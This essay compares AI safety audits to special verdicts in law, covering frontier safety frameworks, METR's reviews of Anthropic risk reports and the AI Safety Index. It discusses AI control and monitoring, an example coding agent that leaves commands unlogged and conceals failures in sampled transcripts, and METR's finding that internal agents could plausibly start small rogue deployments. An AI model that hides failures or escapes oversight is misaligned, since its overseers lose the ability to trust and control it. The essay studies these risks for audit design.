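AI developers say they work this way too. Since 2024, twelve have published frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to the paper, a good framework starts with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. The company then turns this tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds.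 If a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a given level of effectiveness, and if they can't, the company pauses.

Both halves of such a pair would make good questions for an auditor, because other people can check the answers. The claim that the pair keeps the risk within the tolerance is harder to check because it depends on a model of how harm would happen. The company should have to defend that model separately.

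The published frameworks fall far short of this. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their thresholds loosen if the whole industry becomes less careful.

A company that states no tolerance still applies one whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't easily tell what that tolerance is. Stelling and colleagues add that a written tolerance lets people see when a company weakens it.

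Precise thresholds have their own problems. In March the agent ran 48,200 commands, and 4,338 of them never reached the log. If it had also run one harmless, logged command every minute that month, the logged share would have been 95.3%, and the agent would have passed with the same 4,338 commands missing.

The insurer also has to say whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the upper estimate. The agent concealed failures in 2% of the sampled transcripts, but the true rate could be as high as 4%. With a limit of 3%, the agent would pass on the measured rate but fail on the upper estimate. This choice can matter more than whether the limit is 3% or 2.5%, and it's easy to forget until the results arrive.

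### A safety case

Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument in safety cases for advanced AI. The first, inability, is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. The second, control, is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it. The third, alignment, is that the model is unlikely to try.

A control argument for the insurer might start from the claim that the agent can't make a costly change to the claims systems without somebody noticing within a day. It would have to account for the 9% of commands that never reached the log. Perhaps nearly all of them ran on two servers that only print reports and can't alter payments. If so, the missing commands matter much less than the percentage suggests, and a threshold would not have shown this.

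Whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe enough and assembles evidence to support it. But a jury returning a special verdict does not state a conclusion, and it has to answer the awkward questions as well as the convenient ones. In the lifeboat case, counsel's argument for the prisoners was the closest thing to a safety case.

The two therefore work well together, as long as the findings come first. The developer can cite any finding in its safety case but can't reword one, and readers can look through the findings it didn't cite. The insurer could also pay somebody to write the opposite case from the same findings, so that it doesn't hear only the argument of the developer, who wants to sell the agent.

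The findings also need an argument for why they matter. A result of 91% can't be judged good or bad until somebody says what the agent could do with the other 9%. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment are useful because they supply such an argument, and people who reject the rating can say which claim they reject.

### Discretion with reasons

The insurer might prefer to let its head of security decide. She could approve the agent despite the 91% if she judged the unlogged commands harmless, and require it to stay off any server without working logs. No threshold written in February would have produced that decision, which may well be the most sensible one available.

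The danger of discretion is that people may use it without giving reasons. According to Stelling and colleagues, most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The researchers accept that this may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain. But if a company promises only to consider a step, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

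Written reasons are useful only if different findings could have led to a different decision. The head of security should have to name the findings that counted against her decision and say what change in an answer would have reversed it. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded included this information.

### How courts handle "obvious"

All of these methods involve applying the word "safe", which is vague. Courts routinely apply vague words to detailed facts. The closest match to "safe" is probably "obvious" in patent law, where an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

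The leading case is *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), which FindLaw reproduces. Graham had patented a spring clamp that let the shank of a plough lift over buried rocks and snap back. He then patented a modified version, with the shank below a hinged plate instead of above it. Two federal appeals courts applied different rules to this newer clamp and reached opposite results. One upheld the patent because the clamp produced an old result in a cheaper and more advantageous way. The other struck it down because the clamp produced no new result.

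The Supreme Court held that the validity of a patent is ultimately a question of law that depends on several factual inquiries. A court should establish what earlier inventions had disclosed, how the new one differs, and how much skill an ordinary worker in the field has. It can also consider indirect evidence, such as whether the invention sold well or whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem. The court decides whether the invention was obvious only after making these findings. The Supreme Court found Graham's clamp obvious and invalidated his patent.

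Somebody could organise the question of whether a model is safe from misuse in much the same way:

| Obviousness | Safety from misuse |
|---|---|
| What had earlier inventions disclosed? | What harm can people already do without the model? |
| How does the new invention differ? | What does the model add, with its safeguards on? |
| How skilled is an ordinary worker in the field? | How skilled and well funded are the likely attackers? |
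| Did it sell well, and had others failed? | What incidents have there been, and did outside testers fail to cause any? |

The court expected people to disagree about what is obvious even when the facts are settled. It compared the difficulty to that of judging negligence and trusted judges to work out the boundaries case by case. That requires many published decisions. Companies keep most of their safety decisions private, so whoever makes the next one has little to build on.

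The *Graham* court also complained of a "notorious difference" between the standards of the Patent Office and those of the courts. It thought one cause might be how freely examiners used the concept of "invention", which had once been the legal test. Congress changed the test to nonobviousness in 1952, partly because judges had used "invention" in so many senses, and "safe" is now used about as loosely.

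Some inventors accused the courts of raising the standard for patents over the years. The justices replied that the standard had not changed, but more inventions had become obvious as technology advanced. A developer's safeguards may likewise meet a standard one year and fail the same standard the next because attackers have better tools.

The comparison with patent law also fails because a patent court asks what was obvious on a past date, whereas a safety judgment is a forecast. Even if all the auditor's findings are right, the model may still do something next month that none of them suggested.

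### Findings that nobody wrote down

Google built its Android phone software using part of Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned. It copied the labels that programmers use to call up ready-made tasks, but wrote its own code to carry them out. Oracle sued for copyright infringement, and Google replied that the copying was fair use. US law lists four factors for judging fair use, including how much someone copied and how the copying affected the market for the original.

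A jury found for Google. The appeals court reversed that finding, and *The Respective Roles of Judges and Juries in Copyright Fair Use* reports that this was widely believed to be the first time an appeals court had done so. The US Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021), so Google won.

Google had asked the justices to defer to the jury on the whole question, but they refused. They wrote that fair use mixes fact and law and that a reviewing court should try to separate the two. The court should defer to the jury on the underlying facts, such as whether the copying harmed a market, but decide for itself whether those facts amount to fair use. The appeals court had divided the question the same way but reached the opposite conclusion.

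The jurors had said only that the use was fair, not what they thought about the market or anything else. The judges therefore had to work from implied findings, meaning the facts the jurors must have accepted to reach their verdict. A regulator reviewing an auditor's bare statement that a model is safe would have the same problem. It could accept the whole conclusion, start again, or guess what the auditor must have found. The guess would always favour the auditor's conclusion, so it would be useless for checking that conclusion.

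The US Supreme Court also said that judges should usually decide a question that can't be divided any further if the work consists mainly of developing principles for later cases. By that test, the auditor should decide whether two servers had slow clocks. Deciding how much logging is enough for an agent that can alter payments is closer to a judge's work, because other companies will want to follow the answer.

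Juries also give no reasons. An opinion filed at the US Supreme Court (1974) argued that whether an inventor deserves a seventeen-year monopoly "demands reasoned elaboration" and should therefore count as a question of law. Auditors can give reasons, so this argument alone doesn't disqualify them from making the safety judgment.

### The Dean of St Asaph

There is a serious case against taking the conclusion away from the people who find the facts, and it begins with a 1784 trial. William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph in Wales, had republished his brother-in-law's pamphlet in favour of parliamentary reform. He stood trial for seditious libel, roughly the crime of publishing an attack on the government.

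Under the doctrine of the time, the jury could decide only whether Shipley had published the pamphlet and whether its words referred to what the prosecution claimed. The judges alone decided whether it was seditious. Hardly anyone disputed the publication, so the jurors had almost nothing to decide. They tried to make this clear by finding him "guilty of publishing only". After a long argument, the judge treated this as a guilty verdict.

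Crosby (2017), in *R v Shipley (1784)*, calls a guilty verdict of this kind a de facto special verdict. The jury found only that the man had published something, though the verdict sounded like a conclusion about him. The Court of King's Bench upheld the doctrine but eventually discharged Shipley.

Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, defended the doctrine by arguing that jurors don't know the law. *Tasks of Jury and Judge in Defamation Trial* quotes him as saying that jurors who take over the judge's job and get it right are "right by chance only". If each jury could decide for itself what counted as libel, nobody would know what they could safely print. Shipley's barrister, Thomas Erskine, had a decent answer. The judge would still explain the law of libel to the jurors, and they would apply it, as they did in any other criminal trial.

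Erskine's view prevailed eight years later, when the *Libel Act* of 1792, usually called Fox's Libel Act, let juries in libel cases give a verdict on "the whole matter put in issue". Judges could no longer direct them to convict merely because the defendant had published the words and the words had the meaning alleged. But the Act also preserved the jury's right to return a special verdict "in their discretion", so jurors could still stop at the facts if they chose to.

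A developer could easily treat an auditor the way the judges treated Shipley's jury. It might hire the auditor to check whether the developer ran the tests in its framework and reported the results accurately. The auditor truthfully answers yes to both, and the developer announces that the model has passed an independent audit and is safe. Everyone already accepted that the tests took place, but people disputed whether passing them was evidence of safety, and under the contract the auditor could not address that question.

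The 1792 Act suggests a remedy. The auditor should publish the findings separately and then be free to say whether it thinks they show the model is safe. No contract should forbid this. The auditor's opinion needn't be binding, but a developer that calls its model safe over the auditor's objection should have to do so publicly.

### Two justices against Rule 49

In January 1963 the US Supreme Court sent Congress amendments to the rules for civil trials. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas attached a dissenting statement, printed in the Court's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure for the United States District Courts* (1963). They wanted Congress to repeal Rule 49, on special verdicts, rather than just amend it.

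They called the rule "another means utilized by courts to weaken the constitutional power of juries". General verdicts, they argued, had protected free government in England, especially in cases of seditious libel, and some English jurors had gone to jail for insisting on them. They also complained that appeals over special verdicts showed how much confusion the written questions caused, and how easily judges could use them to take a case away from the jury. Four weeks later the same court had to sort out the jury's answers in the insect case.

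The practical complaint also applies to audits, but the constitutional one mostly doesn't, because it concerns protecting citizens from the state, and a developer that wants to release a model isn't much like a pamphleteer facing prison. If anyone in an audit resembles Shipley, it is probably the members of the public who would live with the model's mistakes but have no say in the decision.

### Judge Frank's reply

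Fifteen years earlier, Judge Jerome Frank had argued the opposite in the Second Circuit's *Skidmore v. Baltimore & OR Co* (1948). A railroad had made a man work where it hadn't cleared the snow and ice under a railway car, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The railroad complained that the trial judge had refused to ask for a special verdict. Frank and his colleagues ruled that the judge was entitled to refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever". But Frank spent most of the opinion explaining why judges should use special verdicts.

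Like Sunderland, whom he quoted at length, Frank objected that a general verdict hides mistakes. He also thought the law was plainly wrong to assume that jurors understand the judge's explanation of the rules, since many lawyers couldn't follow those explanations either. Because of that assumption, an appeals court has to order a new trial when the judge words a rule badly, even though the second jury won't understand the corrected version. Jurors who only answer questions of fact need much less instruction in the law, so there are fewer chances for the judge to misstate it or for them to misunderstand it.

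Some people defend the general verdict because it lets juries ignore bad laws without saying so. Their favourite example was the fellow-servant rule, which stopped injured workers from suing an employer when another employee had caused the accident. Many juries refused to apply it. Frank replied that judges may have left the rule in place for so long because juries kept evading it. Other juries did apply it, so whether an injured worker got any money depended on the jury.

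This seems right for audits too. Suppose an auditor thinks the 95% logging threshold is foolish and finds a generous way of counting that turns 91% into 95%. The insurer gets a sensible result this time, but the threshold stays in place, and the next auditor applies it strictly to a different agent. It would be better to report 91% and say in a separate note that the threshold is foolish.

Frank also dealt with an objection that he linked to gestalt psychology. The objection is that someone who has sat through a trial reacts to it as a whole, partly through impressions they can't put into words. Breaking that reaction into findings of fact and a conclusion of law may therefore be artificial and may lose something true. Frank conceded that this might have some force, perhaps more for juries than for judges, but still called special verdicts "clearly better". He didn't really show this, because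 his opinion relies on dozens of lawyers' views about juries and has no measurements of how often either kind of verdict goes wrong.

An evaluator who has spent three weeks with a model may well suspect a problem that none of the questions covers. This is another reason to let auditors add an overall opinion after the findings.

More damagingly, he conceded in passing that jurors in a simple case can see which answers will help the side they favour, so asking for separate answers won't stop a determined jury from getting the result it wants. Auditors can nearly always see this, particularly when the standard is a published threshold. Fixing the threshold early keeps the decision-maker honest, but it also means the person counting log entries knows which number everybody is hoping for. A private customer such as the insurer could avoid this by lodging its thresholds with a third party until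 the findings are final. A regulator can't do that, because the companies it regulates need to know the rules.

### Who decides

A court applies rules it mostly didn't write, has no stake in the outcome, and can bind both sides. Each candidate for the court's role in an AI audit lacks at least one of these advantages.

The developer usually makes the safety judgment now. It knows the most and can act fastest, but it earns money from releasing the model and it wrote the thresholds. It is often unclear who inside the company makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic's described anything like that position in detail.

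The developer's board is a step further from the product. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies set up a team, like those at banks and listed companies, to check the company's controls and report directly to the board. The team could consist of employees, outsiders or both. This would help a board that wants to know about problems. But directors answer to the company, and a board can't easily represent strangers who might suffer from a cyberattack.

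Giving the judgment to the auditor would bring back the general verdict, although with reasons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a single verdict would have to combine all three. The company also normally pays for the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

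An insurer that covers the developer's liability (unlike the insurance company with the coding agent, which is only a customer) would make its judgment by setting a price. It would have good reason to judge the risk accurately, since it loses money if it is too optimistic and business if it is too pessimistic. It could also charge a little more for a weak safeguard without declaring the whole model unsafe. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. But every policy has a limit. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from one a thousand times worse, and the worst disasters are the main reason for auditing these companies.

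A regulator is the closest equivalent to a court because it can bind a company that disagrees and is accountable, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. Its weaknesses are limited expertise and slowness. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which leaves an agency little time to learn about one before the next arrives.

Splitting the safety judgment between a regulator and the developer may help. The regulator could set the standard in advance, which requires legitimacy more than speed, and the developer's board could apply it to the auditor's findings and publish its reasons. The regulator would step in only when the reasons didn't fit the findings. The developer would still make most decisions, but it would no longer set the standard or make the factual findings.

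### What the laws require

Legislators have so far left the first decision to the developer. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law doesn't require a developer to hire outside evaluators, but the framework must describe how the developer uses them to assess catastrophic risks, and when the developer releases a new model, it must disclose how far they were involved.

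The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A real court might therefore one day rule on a developer's conduct, but it would mainly decide whether the company kept its promises, not whether the model was safe. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" commits the company to little, so the company runs little risk of being fined.

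New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts routinely apply the word "unreasonable" to findings of fact, as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it much closer to California's approach, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state requires an auditor's approval before a release.

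The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

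The code also leaves the safety judgment to the developer. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they determine that it meets them. They then send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that would stop being true, and how they made the decision. The developer therefore controls both the threshold and the reasoned discretion used with it. The company also chooses who checks that its risk management works. Commitment 8 of the code, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires the company to make somebody responsible for this check and have the results reported to its board.

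The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties, with powers to fine a company and order it to restrict or withdraw a model, among others. The Commission is therefore the closest equivalent to the judge in a special verdict. It receives written reasons and can overrule them, but the company being judged wrote both the reasons and most of the findings behind them.

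## Recent audits read as special verdicts

METR has come fairly close to writing an AI audit as a special verdict, probably without intending to, although nobody has commissioned one in that form. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest, Anthropic gave METR (2025) an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by an Anthropic team. The May 2026 review is the most useful here. In it, METR divided Anthropic's argument into separate claims, graded each one, and caught a factual error that an overall rating would have hidden.

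### Five claims, three grades each

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of Anthropic's February report. That section addresses the concern that a model able to do research and development without people could speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe arising this way from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any weaker Anthropic model, was very low.

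The argument was roughly as follows. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it can't automate AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field and treats it as an early proxy for the rest, so the model probably can't automate other fields either. Both conclusions depend on the claim about entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer helped assess that claim because the models had reached the top of the scale, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

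METR picked out five claims as the main pillars of the argument:

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
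| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model lacks this ability, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

Rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and adequacy is about whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. In the last column, METR recorded whether it believed the claim, based on this evidence or anything else it knew.

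METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found significant issues with the reasoning behind three of the report's five claims. It was also uncertain whether the model's limits in AI research were enough to show that the overall risk was low, since Anthropic had never argued for treating AI research as a proxy for other fields such as biology. Someone who heard only METR's conclusion would think it had endorsed the report.

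### Agreeing without being convinced

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a branch of science. Anthropic had also privately shared details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. These helped, but METR still needed the evidence from its own tests and from public use.

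The two answers are consistent. A juror can think the cyclist's main witness was useless and still believe the light was red, because a traffic camera recorded it. Readers need METR's view of the conclusion to decide whether to worry about Opus 4.6, and they need the grades for rigour, which were not good, to judge whether Anthropic can tell when a model has become dangerous.

The grades for rigour probably matter more in the long run. Months of uneventful public use can't inform the decision to release the next model, because they come after that decision. METR had relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low, though not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already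 been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees

The most important question in Anthropic's survey was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was one in a million therefore had to give the same answer. Even if all sixteen had given that answer, Anthropic would have learned only that none of them thought the replacement more likely than not, which is a much weaker claim than "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

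The system card for Opus 4.6 discloses that five of the sixteen didn't give that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimate of the model's chances on reflection. It didn't follow up with the eleven who had given the reassuring answer, some of whom may also have misread the question, so the follow-up could hardly have made the result more worrying.

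The follow-up took place in direct messages, and METR saw only summaries. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so it graded this as a minor issue, but it thought people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form.

The form also made its purpose clear. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". (ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is a tier in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards.) The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening line might nudge employees towards ruling the threshold out, and that the label might lead them to understate what the model could do, though it didn't object to telling people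 what a survey is for.

This is much the same problem as a judge asking a jury leading questions, but here the people answering also worked for the company that wanted the answer.

More fundamentally, METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effects on their own work, because of its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the most anyone could get out of a model they had hardly used. If METR is right, better wording and a hundred respondents would improve the survey without making it good evidence.

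### The employee who never answered

In the February report, Anthropic summarized the survey by writing, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." That wasn't accurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different".

The mistake becomes obvious once somebody treats "How many people answered?" as a question of its own. As a list of findings, the survey would look like this:

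| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many employees took part? | 16 |
| How many chose "under 50%" at first? | 11 |
| How many more gave that answer after Anthropic contacted them? | 4 |
| How many never answered directly? | 1 |
| What was the lowest chance that the form let them express? | "Under 50%" |
| Did METR read the follow-up messages? | No, only summaries |

Anthropic's sentence merges eleven unprompted answers, four revised ones and a missing one into a single "none". An overall rating would have hidden this error, because the error makes almost no difference to the rating. METR already thought the survey showed very little, and having fifteen respondents instead of sixteen hardly changes that.

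METR responded to the error with two reviews. In the original, according to METR's summary, counting a missing response as a negative one was a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. Anthropic expected to correct the report, so METR also reviewed the section as it would read after the correction. In this updated review, METR grades the information as sufficient and moves the miscount to an appendix, along with a smaller complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the question. METR published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original.

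The correction changed METR's grade for how Anthropic presented the evidence but not its view of the risk, which is how a correction to a special verdict should work. Grading a text that Anthropic hadn't yet published is stranger, because if the company had never made the change, the updated review would have approved wording that wasn't in the report. METR guarded against this by stating its assumption in a footnote and promising another review if the revised report differed in any way that affected its opinions.

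### Grades that depend on the conclusion

As a special verdict, METR's format is weakest in its scale for rating problems. An issue is "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, "significant" if it adds real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and "critical" if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion.

So METR can't grade a flaw in the survey without first deciding whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous. It more or less acknowledges this. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and if the answers hadn't satisfied it, it would have called some of the issues critical, even though the survey's flaws would have been the same.

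A second auditor could therefore agree with METR about every flaw and still fill in the rigour column differently. The list of issues after the table is less open to such disagreement. For example, anyone with the form can check that its lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50%, whatever they think of the model.

The grades can obscure important findings, as one item on that list shows. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that there could be trouble without full automation, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. In May this was one of several issues that METR thought left the conclusion intact. By November METR had spent months measuring this kind of speed-up. A reader who kept only the conclusion in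 May would have missed the most important point in the review.

### Six facts about four companies

Eleven days after its review of the survey, METR published an audit that separates facts from conclusions more cleanly. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

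Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

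The public report groups six key facts under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covers what harm the agents could do, motive whether they might try, and opportunity whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. In a separate assessment after these facts, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

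This is probably the closest thing to a special verdict that any AI auditor has published. A reader can accept all six facts and still dispute the conclusions METR drew from them. METR also assessed what the agents could do without taking the last step of judging whether that was acceptable, so a regulator that tolerates small rogue deployments and one that tolerates none could both use the report.

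The reassuring half of the assessment depends entirely on the agents' lack of means, but METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months. It designed the exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. It organised the report around companies rather than particular models, so the next round does not have to wait for a new model release.

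### What the companies could keep out

METR's terms with the four companies were better than its earlier ones in an important way, because no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", for reasons that are clear from the terms it described.

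Any company could leave silently any time before it approved the release of confidential information. Since METR wrote the private reports before that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment and then left without the public learning that it had taken part. METR named no company that had withdrawn, but readers couldn't tell if one had left silently. The obvious fix for a special verdict is to publish the list of participants at the start, so that readers can at least see if one is missing later.

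The companies could also redact or anonymise their confidential information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a note. This policy is reasonable for readers who share METR's standard of relevance, but a reader with a different standard may have wanted those details.

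Finally, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It is reasonable to drop claims that the evidence can't support, but a neutral rule would also apply to flattering claims, and METR mentioned only unflattering ones. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them, and that this affected both the terms and its smaller decisions.

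METR deserves some credit for publishing all this, since outsiders could hardly have found it out. It says it stands by its conclusions, and the terms give no reason to think any of the six facts is false. But the terms make it hard to know what other facts METR might have reported.

The terms also vary from one audit to the next. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with an employee, and answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Findings that rest on the developer's word are already weak, and letting the developer edit them makes them weaker, even if the auditor has final approval.

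### Two reviews of the August report

METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. Its review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's checks. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was the third in one year in which METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted how the company had reached it.

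METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, drew on far more evidence. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive internal data. METR answered two questions separately. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

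An audit can find an early warning sign and still correctly rate the risk as low, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that reports only "risk: low" would omit the warning that prompts people to prepare.

The measurements behind this are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

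"About twice as fast" is a finding. Whether it amounts to "dramatic acceleration", the phrase associated with Anthropic's threshold, is a mixed question, and people can answer it for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded, in a separate post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold had apparently been crossed already. The finding would also still hold if the threshold changed, which matters because Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes in its August report.

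Most of the other findings are missing. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is the reverse of a special verdict, because the public got the conclusion without most of the facts.

Anthropic said that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a report meant to warn about rapid progress shouldn't help rivals speed it up. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Every audit could include such a table, but much of the hidden evidence would still be open to several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers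 were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but outsiders can't offer one without seeing it.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could compel Anthropic to hand over the evidence, but Congress would then face the same choice about what to publish.

Six weeks before these redactions, Cotra (2026) had described an ideal much like the special verdict in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions. Otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that trade secrets would prevent perfect transparency.

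Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so investigators should form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do. This conflicts with one part of the special verdict, the requirement that the auditor finalise the list of questions before seeing any results. Her objection is fair for a subject this new. An auditor could address it by labelling the questions added during the investigation, so that readers know which ones the auditor chose after seeing some of the answers.

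### Letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes the opposite approach. For the July edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

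Anthropic got the Index's highest grade with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anybody can understand these grades in a few seconds, which isn't true of METR's reviews. The Index also lets readers compare companies, which METR took care to avoid. Because the Index relies on public evidence, a company can't stop the comparison by withdrawing.

The letter grades leave out a good deal, however. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and received a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which averaged 2.01. Another 0.02 would have raised OpenAI to a C+, the same grade as Anthropic. All three companies received a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads in that area.

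Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The nine indicators for current harms include watermarking, user privacy and military use, so one expert could treat military use as decisive while another barely considered it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. A C average could come from seven Cs or from three As, a C and three Fs.

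The Index publishes its evidence in long grading sheets, so readers can check its findings more easily than many of METR's. But they can't follow how the findings led to the grade. A reader who thinks military use shouldn't count can't take it out of the C+ and see what grade remains.

### What a court would still find missing

| Audit | Separate findings | Overall conclusion | Standard applied |
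|---|---|---|---|
| METR, May review | Five graded claims and a list of issues | Risk is very low | "Very low", without a number |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Six facts | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | None |
| METR, November review and assessment | Some, with most of the best evidence redacted | Risk was low; warning threshold plausibly crossed | Anthropic's own threshold, and "low" |
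| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators | Letter grades | Each expert's own weights |

In all four audits, a reader can dispute one answer without rejecting the rest. In three of them, a reader can also accept the answers and reject the conclusion. This is harder with the Index, because outsiders don't know how the answers produced the grade.

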